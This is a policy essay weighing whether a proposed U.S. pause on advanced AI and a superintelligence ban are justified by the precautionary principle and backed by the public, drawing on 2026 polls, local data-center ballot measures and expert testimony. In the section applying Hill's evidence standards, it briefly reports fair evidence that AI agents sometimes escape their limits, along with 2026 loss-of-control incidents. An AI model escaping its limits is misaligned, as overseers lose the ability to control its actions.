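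The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle is incoherent, because inaction carries risks too. Applied to AI, the principle would forbid continued development, which might cause a catastrophe, and also forbid a pause, which might delay cures and let a less careful country take the lead. Sunstein says people fail to notice the contradiction because they look at only one of the dangers.

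The Rio version avoids this objection because it only rules out one excuse for delay, but for the same reason it doesn't settle whether Congress should impose a pause. In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposes an intermediate version. He would choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only when there are no reliable probabilities, people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the alternatives risk outcomes that nobody could accept. The outcomes must also be realistic, or the rule would require precautions against any imaginable threat.

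An AI pause meets some of these conditions. If Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is right, there are no reliable probabilities, so their argument against using the estimates supports Gardiner's case for caution. The 2026 incidents make a loss of control more realistic than when the only evidence came from laboratories. But a dying patient cares very much about what faster progress might give her. And if an American pause could let a reckless developer abroad get there first, the worst outcome of pausing is also extinction, and the rule favors neither pausing nor continuing. The rule more clearly supports a pause that the other leading countries join.

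Hill's three examples are a better guide to how far caution should go. There is fair evidence that AI agents sometimes escape their limits, and Hill considered fair evidence enough to replace the factory oil. It supports limited measures that would do little damage if the fear proved exaggerated, such as a waiting period or a fixed halt of a few months. The evidence that AI could wipe out humanity is much weaker than Hill required for making people give up cigarettes, so by his standard it doesn't justify a permanent ban or an indefinite pause.

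But every example on Hill's scale involves a mistake that a society can survive. If officials wait too long to have an oil replaced, some workers die, but the factory can still replace it. Less evidence should be enough when the mistake could be final. How much less depends on how much risk people are prepared to run. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), an Institute for Security and Technology survey of American national security professionals, found that most put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 call for a pause. Security experts also can't decide for everyone else how much danger is acceptable.

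## Does an AI pause have democratic backing?

In a democracy, voters and the people they elect decide how much danger is acceptable. Democratic backing can mean that most people support a measure, that a legislature has enacted it, or that voters can still change or end it afterward. Earlier public health measures had different combinations of these. Most of the British public supported a seatbelt law before Parliament passed one. American states passed theirs against the public's stated preference, but voters could overturn them, as they did in Massachusetts. Voters rejected fluoridation in more than half of the early referendums on it, and places such as Calgary have voted on it repeatedly. England's first lockdown rules took effect without a vote in the House of Commons, but they were set to expire after six months.

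An AI pause has considerable public support, but no legislature has enacted one.

### What pollsters asked in September

Pollsters asked Americans about the speed of AI development at least four times in September 2026. The results in the table come from Common Dreams, The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

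| Pollster | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Published September 9 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose pausing advanced AI temporarily and banning superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First, for Politico | September 13–15 | 2,064 adults | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue it for significant benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
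| YouGov, for CBS News | September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | How AI development should proceed | Most would slow it down, very few would stop it |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Whether AI is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, about a quarter the right pace |

The Data for Progress result is the most favorable to Sanders and Casar, with support from 63 percent of Republicans, but respondents only had to say yes or no to the proposal. When Public First gave people a reason for each side, less than half supported a pause and more than a fifth were undecided. People who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 preferred a pause to continuing by 44 percent to 40, and Kamala Harris's voters did so by 58 percent to 28.

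People who told AP-NORC that AI is developing too quickly may want development slowed rather than stopped, which is roughly the view people gave CBS News.

Public First put the same question to more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries. According to Digi24, a Romanian news site, support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in the United Kingdom, and support for continuing ranged from 30 to 40 percent. topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026) calls this a plurality for a pause, which is more accurate than Digi24's description of it as a majority, because only the British figure passed half, and by less than the margin of error.

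### What changes the answers

Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternative offered. In June the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Given a choice between required safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, 66 percent chose the standards and 21 percent the ban, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. Given a choice between a temporary ban and no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent no regulation. Many people who tell a pollster they support a halt would apparently prefer mandatory safeguards if given the option. Sanders and Casar could reply that their pause is supposed to end in safety rules, but it would still stop development first.

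Small differences in wording produce very different headlines. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October survey by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, 73 percent a high risk of it hacking secure computers, and 65 percent a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. The two findings on human survival are compatible, because people can worry about a disaster they think is unlikely. But a politician who quotes only the Quinnipiac figure gives the impression that most voters think extinction is likely.

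Naming a politician has a smaller effect. In June, Verasight (2026) asked 1,690 adults whether AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to a public fund. Support fell from 69 to 64 percent when the question linked the idea to Sanders. A drop of that size would still leave his bill with a majority in the Data for Progress survey.

Sponsors choose a poll's questions and can decline to publish answers they dislike, so who paid for a poll also matters. Data for Progress is a progressive firm that ran another AI survey this year with Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns for strict regulation. A coalition of musicians, actors and writers commissioned the survey reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), which found guardrails more popular than leading China in technology. These sponsors don't make the results false, but AP-NORC's survey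 is safer to rely on because it drew people at random from a national panel and was not backed by a campaign.

### When the question mentions China

Most respondents still favor caution when pollsters mention China, at least if caution doesn't seem to have a downside. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach to managing AI's risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC survey, about 8 in 10 adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

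But the September CBS News survey found that most Americans also want the United States to develop AI faster than China does. Many people evidently want to slow down and stay ahead. Both are possible if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough. Otherwise, a pause in the United States alone would force a choice between the two. Fox did not ask voters to make that choice, and those who favored care may not accept falling behind China.

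Public First came closer to asking about that choice. In Britain and Canada, 53 percent would let their country fall behind for the sake of safety, which is easier to accept in a country that isn't in the lead. Nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Support in the United States for a pause that China ignored is probably lower than the 68 percent for the bill, though these surveys don't show exactly how much lower.

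### The bill's chances

Both versions of the bill are still in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. On December 2, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and called for a pause and a ban. (The phrase has no legal effect in a senator's speech.) He plans to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*.

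Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress after winning them in November. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, responded by calling for the pause, the ban and a federal regulator. Her party may not follow her. In August, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (Axios, 2026) found that likely Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding the subject of a pause, while midterm candidates of both parties were more willing to support a halt to new data centers. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centers.

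Even a united Democratic Party would not be enough to enact the pause. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", could veto anything that passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Unless he changes his mind or many Republicans break with him, the pause is very unlikely to become law before his term ends in January 2029.

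The White House prefers voluntary commitments. Companies have promised the White House that they will pay for the power their data centers need, and in September Trump said that several technology leaders had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. This approach has some democratic authority because it is an elected president's policy. But voters cannot enforce a company's promise, and most seem to want something stronger. In Verasight's survey, 81 percent of Americans supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system it considered risky.

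Once the law was enacted, voters would have uneven control over it. The president would choose who ran the new department, and so largely how long the pause lasted, while only Congress could lift the superintelligence ban. The public likes the idea of a regulator. The Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a University of Maryland survey in which 80 percent of people nationally, including 79 percent of Republicans, supported a federal agency to oversee AI. The public has less confidence in the people who would be in charge. In May, CBS News (2026) found that two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well. People who want a strong agency but distrust politicians have good reason to want an end date and regular votes as well.

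### What voters decided about data centers

On November 3, towns and counties in ten U.S. states voted on data centers, the warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run AI models, among other things.

News outlets gave different totals. The day after the vote, Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counted 45 measures, of which 33 restrictions had passed and six more were on course to pass, while five places had not reported. Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* reported restrictions passing in 43 of 44 votes, and Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported "nearly 40" measures. After officials finished counting, National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) put the total at 41, with voters favoring limits in 40. Sanders told the Senate that 46 of 47 communities had voted for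 limits. His figure matches the tally for all of 2026 by the elections website Ballotpedia, which Chen (2026) reports in *Election results 2026*.

Some totals differ because the count was unfinished or covered a longer period, and the people keeping them also seem to define "data-center measure" differently. The result is the same in every count. The industry's best-known success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected compulsory public hearings for large industrial projects.

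These votes are poor evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence. The most common restriction, especially in the Midwest, was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts. In Kansas, one measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Neither limit depends on what the computers are doing, so a company could train a dangerous model in the next county even though a large center that only streamed films would be illegal. Landes also warns against treating local decisions about permits and costs as a vote on superintelligence.

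Campaigners heard much the same from voters. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Capital B that people he visited almost always brought up data centers and utility bills. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two, so the result doesn't show how many had AI itself in mind.

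Local bans also do little to slow the industry. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 bans have delayed only three developments, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027.

Still, the ballots show how hard people will work to get a say. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, residents went back out to collect signatures hours before the deadline and qualified with 17 to spare. More than 76 percent of voters then approved their limit. Nationally, citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. Data Center Resistance, a group on the winning side, estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. A petition and a vote are stronger backing than an answer to a pollster, but here they back limits on data centers, and the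 support comes from the people who have to live near them.

### People in other countries

A majority of Americans can't consent for people in other countries. The six countries in the Politico survey are all rich and have a total of about 650 million people, or 8 percent of the world's population. A patient in Nigeria would have no vote on an American pause, though she might miss out on a cure because of it or die because it didn't happen.

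Congress still doesn't need the world's permission to restrict American companies. Britain's tobacco law will probably cost farmers in Malawi some sales, but few people think those farmers should have had a vote on it. Governments are normally free to stop their own companies from making something, even if foreigners want to buy it. Exposing foreigners to danger is harder to defend, so if the companies' warnings are right, people abroad have a stronger complaint about American AI development than about an American pause.

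The European Union has almost no developers of the most advanced models, as topontiki.gr notes, so Europeans who want a pause can't get much of one by voting for it at home. They depend on the US and Chinese governments to restrict the developers in those countries.

Agreements between governments would come closer to consent, and the bill would commit the United States to seeking them. The Maryland survey found that large majorities of both parties in competitive states and districts favored treaties to regulate large-scale AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that countries could agree to a moratorium out of self-interest as they come to see losing control of AI as more damaging, though it concedes that public concern doesn't necessarily change policy. Even if a treaty succeeded and China's government bound its developers, Chinese voters can't remove that government, so its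 signature would be little evidence of whether they agreed.

### Whose word voters take

Hardly any voter can judge whether a future AI system would escape human control, and neither can Sanders, who said, "I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts," according to the Hindustan Times. Voters have long relied on specialists in this way. For example, few people who supported seatbelt laws had studied crashes.

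Many of the experts on AI have a conflict of interest because they work for companies that sell it. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI warn of danger and propose rules that their own firms would have to follow, while Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips, plays down the danger. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports that political groups with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $55 million on candidates of both parties in the 2026 races.

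In all six countries in the Politico survey, more people thought AI workers' warnings were sincere than thought they were marketing. Yet 43 percent of Americans told Verasight that companies design the regulations they propose to benefit themselves, and it is reasonable to believe the warnings while distrusting the proposed regulations.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, calls the Politico results a classic technology panic. He notes that in every country but Spain at least a third of people had rarely or never used AI, and he expects fear to fade as they gain experience. Seatbelt opponents did calm down after the laws took effect, which gives his prediction some support. But young Americans use AI more than older Americans and are also more worried about it. Fox News found voters under 30 three times as likely to use AI monthly as those 65 and over, and in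 the ABC survey 65 percent of Americans under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those 40 and over.

News coverage may also have raised the September figures. Public First began its interviews five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and one day after Amodei called for a slower pace. But Fox News had found a wish for caution nine months earlier, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a survey in which about 60 percent of people supported the call for a six-month pause in 2023.

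Unlike pollsters, Congress can help address the shortage of independent information. Its committees can summon company scientists, demand internal test results and hear from critics with no financial stake. If the public still supported a pause after such hearings, that would be stronger evidence of democratic backing than the current polls.

### Is there time for a long debate?

Britain debated seatbelts for eight years. An equally long debate about AI would end in 2034, but Coxon says many of his colleagues privately fear that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If they are right, waiting for the public to make up its mind would amount to deciding against a pause.

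People disagree about whether haste is needed, so urgency alone can't justify Congress skipping the debate. Haste also leads to bad drafting. The sponsors reworded their description of superintelligence within three weeks of announcing it, and Landes expects the definition to face a constitutional challenge. A prison term of up to 20 years shouldn't depend on wording that few legislators have examined.

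However, seatbelt laws lasted for reasons other than a long debate, and Congress doesn't have to settle everything at once. As with emergency health rules, a six-month pause that lapsed unless Congress renewed it would need much less prior debate than a permanent ban, because opponents would get a second chance and legislators would know more by then. The bill instead combines an open-ended pause with a permanent ban in one vote.

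### Nobody voted for superintelligence either

In September, Sanders told a forum in Washington that the public had "virtually no input into the AI revolution" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*). This is his best answer to the charge that a pause is undemocratic. If stopping AI development requires the consent of the people it affects, so does continuing it, and a few companies are continuing without that consent.

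Defenders of the industry can reply that inventors have never needed a vote to sell their products, and that there was no referendum on the car. Letting inventors proceed without a vote makes sense when buyers bear most of the risk, or when courts can make a manufacturer pay for the damage afterward. It makes much less sense for a product whose makers say it could kill people who never bought it, since there would be nobody left to compensate.

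Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT for recipes and help with homework. This shows that they like the current product, but not that they consent to the risks of a successor that nobody can control.

A better reply is that Americans elected a president who chose not to impose a pause, and a Congress that has not overruled him. Elected officials are entitled to decide to leave an activity alone. But inaction is a weak mandate when the bill has never left committee and only 31 percent of adults approve of how Trump is dealing with AI.

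As with fluoridation, neither pausing AI development nor continuing it can have everyone's consent. People who want more advanced AI can't get it during a pause, and people who fear it can't opt out if someone builds it. A majority that voted for a pause might not be acting paternalistically toward its own members, but it would still overrule everyone else.

The lack of public consent to AI development therefore removes an objection to a pause, but it supports mandatory testing or licensing just as well. The AI Policy Institute's survey suggests that most voters would prefer rules of that kind. If Congress held hearings on the bill and then voted it down, AI development would have more democratic backing than it has now, and people who had demanded a vote would have to give that result some weight.
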